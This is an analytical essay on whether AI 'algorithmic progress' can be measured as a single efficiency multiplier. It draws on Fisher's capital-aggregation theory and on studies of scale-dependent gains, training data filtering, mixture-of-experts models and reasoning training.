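In Fisher's model, each firm owns its own kind of machine. The machines stay where they are, while workers move to wherever they add most to total output. Every firm has constant returns to machines and workers together. *On the Simultaneous Existence of Full and Partial Capital Aggregates* (Fisher, 1981) restates that, when each firm has one kind of machine, a capital stock exists if and only if all technical differences are capital-augmenting, meaning that one machine of any kind is equivalent to a fixed number of machines of another kind.

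The three machines in the table illustrate what this rules out. The last two columns give each machine's hourly earnings after wages, with the hourly wage measured in units of output.

| Machine | Output per hour | Workers | Earnings at a wage of 1 | Earnings at a wage of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

Machine B is worth two of machine A whether wages are low or high. Machine C is worth barely more than one A when wages are low but three when they are high, so its value can't be expressed as a fixed number of A's.

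The general argument starts from separability:

1. Machines form a single quantity only if the number of workers in the economy doesn't affect how many machines of one kind replace one of another.
2. A machine's contribution to total output is what it produces minus what its workers would have produced elsewhere. If it makes q with n workers, and the last worker anywhere adds w, the contribution is q − wn.
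3. Hiring more workers into the economy lowers w. The contributions of two kinds of machine must therefore keep the same ratio, k, at every w.
4. Each machine already has the best number of workers, so a small rise in w lowers its contribution by n for each unit. For the ratio to stay at k, the first machine must have k times as many workers as the second, and so must also produce k times as much. It is then simply k machines of the second kind.

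In *Aggregate Production Functions*, Fisher (1981) uses an equivalent test, which requires two firms to have the same output per worker whenever the last worker adds the same output in each. A and B both make 5 units per worker, but C makes 10.

The converse is easier to prove. If every machine counts as some number of standard machines, all firms have the same technology once we count machines in those units. Workers then spread evenly over the standard machines, and total output depends only on how many workers and standard machines there are.

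Fisher also shows that a single kind of machine needs no such condition if firms can move it around freely. A laboratory can likewise switch computer processors from one training method to another, so raw operations can be added up. The training method corresponds to the technology built into Fisher's machines. Effective compute is a true total only if C operations under the new method do what gC operations did under the old one, with the same g at every C and in every skill. Fisher calls the conditions for machines "surely very strong and unlikely to be fulfilled in practice".

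Economic models of AI often use a fixed g anyway, at least as a starting point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 as one simple measure of algorithmic efficiency. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The paper adds that a fuller account would allow for other capabilities and for gains that change with scale.

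### Two networks, one body of text

Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, many language models used long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas attention gives a Transformer direct access to any earlier token. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT compared the two in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised).

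Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on samples of the same web text. They trained each network on 40 tokens per parameter. The largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations and the largest LSTM run about 10¹⁷, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. They tuned the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step, separately for each type. They used a one-layer LSTM because it did better than a two-layer one, and left out a standard LSTM technique that made results worse with this much text.

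They measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. Even a perfect model would have some loss because text is never fully predictable, and they put this minimum at 1.9. They subtracted it and fitted a curve to the best results for each type of network at 10¹⁶ operations or more.

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77-fold at the amount of compute typical of 2017.

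Accounts of the paper disagree about the compute scale at which the larger gain occurs. Epoch AI places the first version's gain of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, while Forethought puts a gain of 28 at around 10¹⁷. Part of the difficulty is that the Transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations to reach the same loss that the LSTM reaches with nearly 10¹⁸, so the scale depends on which network is meant. The LSTM's figure is also well above the compute used in its largest run, so the gain of 29 seems to rely on extending a fitted curve.

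Most of the other changes they tested had about the same effect at every scale. They built a "Retro" Transformer by undoing four improvements made since 2017, such as a better way of encoding token order. Its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as the modern Transformer's, so those improvements come close to Fisher's condition, at least for loss.

Multiplying the separately measured gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency gain for the modern Transformer over the LSTM in the small-scale tests, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. An index that multiplied published gains would have overstated this one almost threefold.

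### A steeper curve makes a growing gain

The shape of the curves explains why the Transformer's advantage grows. Suppose the loss above the floor is aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one, where C is training compute. A larger α or β means that loss falls faster.

1. With compute C, the new method reaches a loss of bC^(−β).
2. The old method reaches the same loss with compute C′, where a(C′)^(−α) = bC^(−β). Solving this gives C′ = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α).
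3. The gain is C′ divided by C:

g(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is constant. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows as a power of compute.

Two points are enough to estimate that power. Between them, the loss above the floor falls from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36. Gundlach and colleagues report an exponent of 0.094 for their Transformer, so it needs 1.36^(1/0.094), or about 26, times as much compute to get from the first point to the second. The gain rises from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7. Since 26^0.4 is about 3.7, the gain grows roughly as C^0.4, and each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies it by 2.5. The LSTM's exponent would be 0.094/1.4, or about 0.067.

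The difference between exponents of 0.094 and 0.067 looks small on a graph, but it eventually outweighs almost everything else and makes extrapolation risky. Extending the C^0.4 rule from 3 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale of a large run in 2023, gives a gain of about 5,000-fold. An exponent of 0.3 would give about 1,400-fold. If the 1.3 × 10²² operations are the LSTM's and not the Transformer's, the original curves give only about 450-fold.

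### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

An efficiency gain can change with scale even when the architecture stays the same. A laboratory has to divide its compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later studies traced Kaplan's result partly to the small size of the models and partly to how the team counted parameters.

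Gundlach and colleagues worked out the cost of the older rule from Hoffmann's formula for loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With 1.3 × 10²² operations, Kaplan's rule gives a network of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The formula gives an optimum of about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The first network has too little text for its size, so its loss above the floor is 0.53 instead of 0.43. Splitting compute optimally between parameters and tokens could reach 0.53 with between a quarter and a third of the compute.

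| Training compute | Gain from changing to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

The gain first shrinks and then grows, because the two rules nearly agree at around 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. A researcher who compared them only in that range would conclude that the change hardly mattered. These figures assume that Hoffmann's formula is correct and that developers followed Kaplan's rule. For many models, nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers followed.

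### One algorithm, many numbers

Gundlach and colleagues use these pieces to reconstruct the progress from LSTMs to the models of 2023. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, switching to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold efficiency gain. Chinchilla scaling multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else they count multiplies it by about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. At small scales, they find a total gain of less than a hundredfold. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated a 22,000-fold gain since 2012, based on the records of hundreds of models.

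An index of "algorithmic progress" would therefore need to state the scale it refers to, even if it measured only loss. Forethought illustrates this with the paper's first version, which estimated a 21,400-fold gain up to 2025 for models that grew along with the largest training runs. For models held at 10¹⁸ operations, the same innovations give only a 155-fold gain, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

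The choice of reference method matters just as much. Suppose a company keeps the same Transformer design and uses about four times as much compute each year. Its unchanged algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, according to the first version's extrapolation, but show no improvement when compared with the previous year's Transformer. Adding a feature with a constant gain of 2 would double the measured gain once in both comparisons and leave both growth rates unchanged.

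This affects any forecast that treats algorithms and compute as separate causes. If the efficiency gain grows as C^0.4, effective compute grows as C^1.4, so using ten times the compute gives about 25 times the effective compute. A forecaster who attributed the extra 2.5-fold increase to research would expect such gains to continue after training runs stopped growing.

Small tests can also rank methods wrongly. Suppose one method has a constant gain of 3, while another has a gain of 1.5 at 10¹⁸ operations, growing with compute as C^0.2. At 10²⁴ operations, the second method's gain is about 24. A laboratory that tested both at 10¹⁸ and kept the better one would miss most of the possible gain at 10²⁴.

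On a single measure, the efficiency gain still has a definite value at each scale. If the curves really are power laws, the gain at any scale can be calculated from its value at one reference scale and the exponent at which it grows. Publishing the reference value without the exponent leaves readers unable to work out the gain at other scales.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The most obvious weakness is how far the conclusion extrapolates beyond the experiments. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and notes that scale dependence might itself depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' revision shows how sensitive the result is. The measured gains rose slightly, from 6.3 and 26 to 7.9 and 29, but the extrapolated gain from switching to a Kaplan-scaled Transformer fell from 725 to 352, and the total fell from 6,930 to 3,360.

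The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. For example, removing one standard technique lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gaps in older comparisons of training procedures also shrank once someone found the right settings.

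The experiments also leave out post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Forethought expects post-training gains to grow with scale too, because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. But it knows of no study that has measured how these gains change with compute, and it considers the question very uncertain.

Scale dependence can't explain all recent progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

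I would nevertheless expect the direction of the result to hold.

The September 2026 post *pretraining progress is mostly data* compares published Transformer recipes from 2019 and 2025. It finds a gain of only 3.7 at 10¹⁹ operations, which agrees with the small differences between the Retro and modern Transformers at somewhat smaller sizes. Its experiments were too small to rule out larger gains at larger scales.

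### Do newer architectures change the slope?

Whether the problem persists depends on whether architectures developed since 2017 also have steeper curves. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that they don't, because generic mechanisms fix the exponents of all current large language models, and architecture and data change only the coefficients. If so, gains between these models would be the same at every scale, as Fisher's condition requires. LSTMs could still have a different exponent, since the claim covers only current models.

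By contrast, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that scaling exponents can change. The largest changes came from model growth, in which a network gets bigger during training. One such network with 7.4 billion parameters matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks using about a twentieth of the compute, and the saving increased with scale. This is direct evidence against fixed exponents, from models hundreds of times larger than the MIT team's.

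Mixture-of-experts models are another test. They replace part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so a model can have many more parameters without using many more operations. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant twofold gain for this design from earlier studies. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the gain over ordinary, or dense, models grows as a power of compute, and also as the model uses a smaller fraction of its experts for each token.

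Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² operations for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To check it, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: one that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The first model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from the smaller runs.

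Other work doesn't settle how fast the gain grows with scale. Forethought cites a study that finds a gain of a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰ operations, which also increases with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in scaling laws, not their exponents. If the gain is 7 instead of 2, the reconstructed total for 2023 rises from 3,360 to about 11,800, although developers found some of the best ways to scale experts only after 2023.

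### Different rates at different levels

Analysts often measure progress without scaling experiments. They choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and calculate how fast the compute requirement fell. If better methods steepen the scaling curve, the measured rate should depend on the level chosen.

Ho and colleagues model capability as a linear function of log compute, k × log(compute) + b. In their main estimate, they assume that progress raises b, which gives the same efficiency gain at every capability level. In an appendix, they consider what happens if progress raises k instead. Suppose the old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the new one gains 15, and both score 50 at 10²⁰ operations. To score 65, the old method needs 10^21.5 operations and the new one needs 10²¹, a gain of about 3 times. To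 score 95, they need 10^24.5 and 10²³, a gain of about 32 times.

Measured rates vary enormously. Epoch AI lists direct estimates by Ho and colleagues ranging from 2× to 400× a year, with a central value of 10×. Another analysis has a median of 16× a year across capability levels, but a rate of about 30,000× a year at one level.

Much of this spread is probably noise, because each level has only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. That gap mostly reflects a difference between two companies, but treating it as one month of progress would imply a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year. A clearer test would compare the progress of frontier models at very different amounts of compute, which Ho and colleagues leave to future work.

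## New architectures and new training data: when skills move through one quantity

A new training method gives the same efficiency gain in every skill if all the skills depend on a single quantity and the method changes only the compute needed to reach each value of that quantity. The obvious candidate for this quantity is pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training. In experiments, new architectures often come close to meeting this condition, but new training text mostly doesn't.

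### One loss, many skills

Let L(C) be the loss that the old method reaches with compute C, and let fᵢ(L) be the level in skill i of a model with loss L. Each skill improves as loss falls. Suppose the new method reaches every loss with g times less compute. Equal gains then follow in three steps:

1. With compute C, the new method reaches the loss L(gC).
2. If the functions fᵢ are the same for both methods, the new model's level in skill i is fᵢ(L(gC)).
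3. The old method reaches exactly that level with compute gC, so the gain in skill i is g.

The functions can have any shape, so mathematics may improve suddenly below a certain loss while factual recall improves steadily. g can also vary with the size of the run. If skills depended only on loss, the Transformer's 29-fold gain over the LSTM at one level of loss would apply equally to recall, coding and mathematics.

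The result fails when the functions relating loss to skill shift. Suppose the old method's loss approaches a floor of 1.5, and the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.1). A new method reaches a loss of 2.5 with half the compute the old method needs, but its training text contains more mathematics and less trivia. The new model solves mathematics problems as well as an old model with a loss of 2.4, but answers factual questions only as well as an old model with a loss of 2.6.

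| Skill | Loss of an old model with the same level | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Coding | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Factual recall | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The old method needs (1.0/0.9)¹⁰, or 2.9, times as much compute to reduce loss from 2.5 to 2.4, and this factor multiplies the twofold gain in loss. In recall, the new method is worse than the old one. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a shift of 0.1, which would be easy to overlook on a graph, makes the gains very unequal.

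### Same text, different network

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which changes to training shift these functions. They trained Llama networks, which are Transformers, and Mamba networks, which carry a running memory forward instead of using attention. Each had about 420 million parameters. Adding published models of other sizes gave them more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different stages of training.

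Researchers measured each checkpoint's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Plotting one against the other gives a curve for each training recipe. They then changed one ingredient of the recipe at a time. If the new checkpoints lay on the old curve, the change had not altered the relationship between the two losses.

Network size, context length and learning rate had almost no effect on the curves, and the architecture and tokenizer had little. Changing the training text shifted the curves a lot.

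The table gives results for Mamba and Llama, in that order, after training on about eight billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains general web pages, and the Pile combines many sources, such as academic papers and code. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag tests how well a model predicts the likely continuation of a description of an everyday scene.

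| Training text | Average loss on general text | Loss on MMLU | Loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63, 3.58 | 2.14, 2.24 | 3.01, 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.61, 3.58 | 5.04, 5.33 | 2.94, 2.95 |
| The Pile | 3.41, 3.41 | 4.51, 4.46 | 3.23, 3.26 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predict general text about equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu models have less than half the loss on MMLU and a slightly higher loss on HellaSwag. No function of the average loss could give both results. Within each row, though, two very different architectures have almost the same losses, as the one-quantity condition requires.

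The match between architectures isn't perfect. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 5.27 and Llama 5.73, although the two predicted unseen FineWeb-Edu text equally well. That difference could represent a lot of compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point to two design choices that may move the curves. These are using the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them, and adding layers to a network during training, which is a form of the model growth that changed scaling exponents in the experiments described earlier.

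Their tests covered common sense, science and exam knowledge, but not coding or long calculations. Most of the evidence against the condition for architectures comes from skills such as those two.

### Experts remember more than they reason

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, argue that the mixture-of-experts design helps with memorising much more than with reasoning.

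Part of their argument relies on counting. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n items yes or no, and a network with W parameters of c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) different functions, so memorising an arbitrary list of n labels takes at least n/c parameters. A dense network uses all of its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model can divide the list among its experts and run only the expert that holds the relevant entry.

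Some reasoning problems can't be divided in this way, such as deciding whether a path of two steps connects two points in a network of points and lines. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a one-layer Transformer needs a certain width to solve this problem, meaning enough numbers to describe each token, and that no number of narrower experts can replace that width.

Their small experiments agreed with the theory. When models memorised phone books of invented names and numbers, a mixture-of-experts model that used 42 million parameters per token outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. But when the task was to find the shortest route between two of 50 points, adding experts barely helped.

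They also trained language models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text, and compared mixture-of-experts and dense models that had the same loss. The mixture-of-experts models did better on questions about world knowledge and about equally well on common sense and mathematics. Switching to this architecture therefore improves recall more than the change in loss suggests, and improves reasoning by about as much as it suggests. Tian's team used loss to measure the sevenfold saving for such models, so that figure probably understates the gain in recall.

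In a follow-up, *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem for mathematics. They trained models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. On trivia questions and HellaSwag, the error rate followed the training loss, whatever fraction of the experts each token used. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, adding experts helped only up to a point, after which results got worse even though training loss kept falling.

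Each token still used the same number of experts, so the extra ones added few operations. Past that point, adding experts gave a gain above 1 in trivia but below 1 in mathematics. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra computation at answer time closed the gap.

Jelassi and colleagues found that knowledge departs from the curve, whereas Nakamura and colleagues found that mathematics does. The first study compared dense models with mixture-of-experts models, and the second compared models with few and many experts. In both, parameters that are inactive for most tokens help recall more than reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate or the parameters' starting values could produce a similar gap. The learning rate had no visible effect in *LLMs on the Line*, perhaps because the two studies used different tests.

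Skills can also respond differently to the balance between network size and the amount of training text. Roberts and colleagues trained models of many sizes at nine levels of compute. For a given amount of compute, the best network for knowledge questions was larger and trained on less text than the best network for coding. Part of this difference came from how much of the training text was relevant to each skill, but a difference remained when they compared the skills at equal shares of relevant text. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and so take up more parameters.

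A laboratory therefore can't find the best network size without deciding which skills it wants. At the smallest scale, changing the text used to measure loss changed the best number of parameters by more than 30%. The effect was smaller in larger runs but still exceeded 10% at the three largest scales. The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling, which made networks smaller and gave them more text, therefore probably improved coding more than recall.

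### Filtering the web

FineWeb-Edu shows that the choice of training text can save a lot of compute on some tests and none on others. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had a language model rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a small program to imitate the ratings, ran it on 15 trillion tokens of web text, and kept the 1.3 trillion tokens in documents that scored at least 3.

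They then trained identical networks with 1.71 billion parameters on different collections. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. The one trained on Matrix, the next best public collection on this test, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score. Because the networks were the same size, compute was proportional to the number of tokens, so the efficiency gain on MMLU was about eightfold.

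Other skills improved less or got worse. Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-off of 3 to balance scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning against scores on tests like HellaSwag. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered collection with more conversational text. After training on 350 billion tokens of each, models scored higher on MMLU and school science with FineWeb-Edu, and higher on HellaSwag and a test of common sense with DCLM. FineWeb-Edu's gain relative to DCLM is therefore above 1 on the first two tests and below 1 on the others.

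Loss doesn't establish which training text is better either, because the result can depend on the text used to measure it. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on the unfiltered version predicted Reddit posts and general web pages better, while a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and computer programs better. A researcher who uses loss as the one underlying quantity therefore has to choose which text to measure it on.

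*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports compute multipliers separately for ten tests. It draws on more than 500 models trained with about 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. For each test and each selection of training text, the researchers fitted a curve of accuracy against compute, then averaged the horizontal gap between the curves.

The table shows gains over unfiltered web text for three filters, each of which kept 10% of the tokens. The first, used for DCLM, selects text that resembles clear explanations and answers. The second selects documents similar to practice questions for the ten tests, and the third selects documents similar to questions from 39 other tests. PIQA tests practical knowledge about everyday objects.

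| Test | DCLM filter | Similar to the ten tests | Similar to 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| TriviaQA | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 9.7 | 0.5 |
| Average score on all ten | 2.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The DCLM filter cuts the compute needed for a given ARC-Easy score by about 90% but saves none on PIQA. With the third filter, reaching a given PIQA score takes twice as much compute as with unfiltered text, even though the average score has a gain of 3.1.

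When gains are small, the efficiency gain measured on an average score is roughly a weighted geometric mean of the gains on the individual tests. Each test's implicit weight is proportional to how fast its score rises with compute, so a test on which models hardly improve counts for little. For the DCLM filter, an equally weighted geometric mean of all ten gains also comes to 2.6, but the arithmetic mean is 3.7 and the harmonic mean is 2.0.

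The choice of tests matters even more. The filter with the highest gain on the ten tests selected text similar to those tests. The researchers used it to select 1.4 trillion tokens, trained a model with seven billion parameters on them, and evaluated it on the 39 other tests. The model averaged 44.2%, the same as a model trained on unfiltered text, and scored lower in symbolic problem solving, at 20.8% instead of 22.5%.

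The gains also depend on the starting data. On a cleaner collection of web text that already included rewritten documents, the DCLM filter raised the ARC-Easy score by only 3.2 and the average score by 1.9.

Measuring loss on the test itself doesn't make it the one quantity that determines accuracy. On TriviaQA, models trained on different selections of text had different accuracies at the same loss, so each selection needed its own fit between loss and accuracy.

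More recent filters still produce uneven results. *Edu-QuRating* (September 2026) replaces the FineWeb-Edu part of a training mixture with text chosen by a more detailed measure of educational quality. Average scores rose, but scores on MMLU and its variants hardly changed, and results on common sense were mixed. The paper compared single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Is most progress data progress?

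These uneven gains from better text could matter a lot for a total, because Epoch AI suggests in Gradient Updates that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Its best guess is that this progress amounts to 10× a year. At that rate, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would have brought a millionfold gain, which is hard to explain by the differences between their designs.

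Epoch AI says the best argument for this view comes from Beren Millidge's blog post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge observes that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to training text, which developers now select or generate to match the tasks they care about. He also notes that two companies that produce training data for AI labs each had revenues of around $1 billion.

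On this account, progress from data is uneven almost by design. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 would easily beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill that nobody tests because nobody needs it. Gains could therefore be high across popular benchmarks but below 1 in many skills that the benchmarks leave out. People who only want the tested skills lose nothing, but an untested skill may not have improved as much.

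Millidge admits that the post offers little detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new architectures on old and new text with the same compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes such an experiment, with model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer text gave a gain of 12.0, and newer recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

Multiplying these two figures gives 44, but the post's estimate for changing both together is 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years.

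The 12-fold gain also depends on the tests used, which were ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice ones. The Pile did much worse in this experiment than an older collection of web pages, probably because its academic papers, legal opinions and code help little with such questions. According to the post, coding tests would give very different figures.

MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to scale dependence, the rival explanation. The two explanations may partly describe different things, because MIT FutureTech's work measures loss, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that better data improves benchmark scores more than loss. The latter post includes a guess that better data accounts for a factor of 8 in the 600-fold fall since 2019 in the cost of matching GPT-2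 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but it leaves the general size of the effect uncertain.

Epoch AI is also unsure that the numbers add up. Some studies try to exclude models trained on the output of other models, yet still find very fast progress. For models that do learn from others, part of the gain may come from not counting the compute used to train the original model. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

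Filtering may also help large models less than small ones. *pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that a large network has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text, and that strict filtering would leave so little text that the network would have to train on it many times. In the experiments with ten tests, keeping the best 3% of one collection worked best at 10²⁰ operations, but the fitted trend favors keeping 30% at 10²³. The 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ operations may therefore be a poor guide to how much the largest models gain from better data.

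## Reasoning training: large gains on some skills and little on others

After pretraining, developers can train a model further on problems whose answers a computer can check. This produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. This training has brought very large efficiency gains in mathematics and almost none in some other skills, and a few of the gains may not be finite.

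### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes whatever worked more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had a model make 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

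The checker scores only the answer. If the model gets more answers right when it checks its steps or tries a second approach, it learns to do so more often, and its reasoning tends to get longer. But if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs answers that are easy to check and a model that already succeeds sometimes.

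### A tenfold gain on science and mathematics

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain by calculating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score.

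The gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Gains for other pairs of models and on two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

The gains from reasoning training differed between tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The pattern was inconsistent even across the two mathematics tests, where the GPT models gained more on Mock AIME and the Claude models gained more on MATH.

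About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did little better at GeoBench, which involves guessing where someone took a photograph, or at a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and editing. Fiction is hard to grade automatically, which may partly explain these results. But reasoning models did well on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, so how easily answers can be checked is only a rough guide to how much a skill improves. The share of real work that sees no improvement may also be higher than 10%, because benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with checkable answers.

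The tenfold estimate is rough. It assumes, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. It also does not account for other training improvements that may have helped the models on the fitted curve, so it could understate the gain from reasoning.

A bigger difficulty is that reasoning models use more compute every time they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. In the Claude comparison, longer thinking accounted for roughly half of the gain, so a tenfold gain would be about 3.2-fold from training times 3.2-fold from longer thinking. A company that answers millions of questions would pay for the longer thinking every time, and a gain measured only in training compute leaves out that cost.

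### Earlier techniques were uneven too

Reasoning training continued a pattern that Davidson and colleagues had found in 2023. Toolformer, a model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a gain of more than 20 in factual knowledge and mathematics but none in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, had an even wider spread. "Majority voting" in the table means the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

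| Test | Gain from further training | Gain with majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science exams) | 5 | 12 |

Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high. They calculated the figures by assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute and extrapolating far beyond any real model. The direct evidence for MATH is that Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, which implies a gain of more than 67-fold.

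A gain may also be huge because extra compute raises scores very little, rather than because the technique raises them a lot. Suppose a technique adds six points on each of two tests. If ten times the compute also adds six points on the first test, the gain there is 10. If ten times the compute adds only two points on the second, matching the technique takes three tenfold increases, and the gain there is 1,000.

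### What newer measurements show

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 models to estimate the best score developers can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses the 98th percentile of scores after post-training, so that a few outliers don't determine the result. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, a curve fitted to one period still fitted the next, up to March 2025, so new methods brought little gain on those benchmarks over those periods. But in competition mathematics, the best score at a given amount of compute kept rising.

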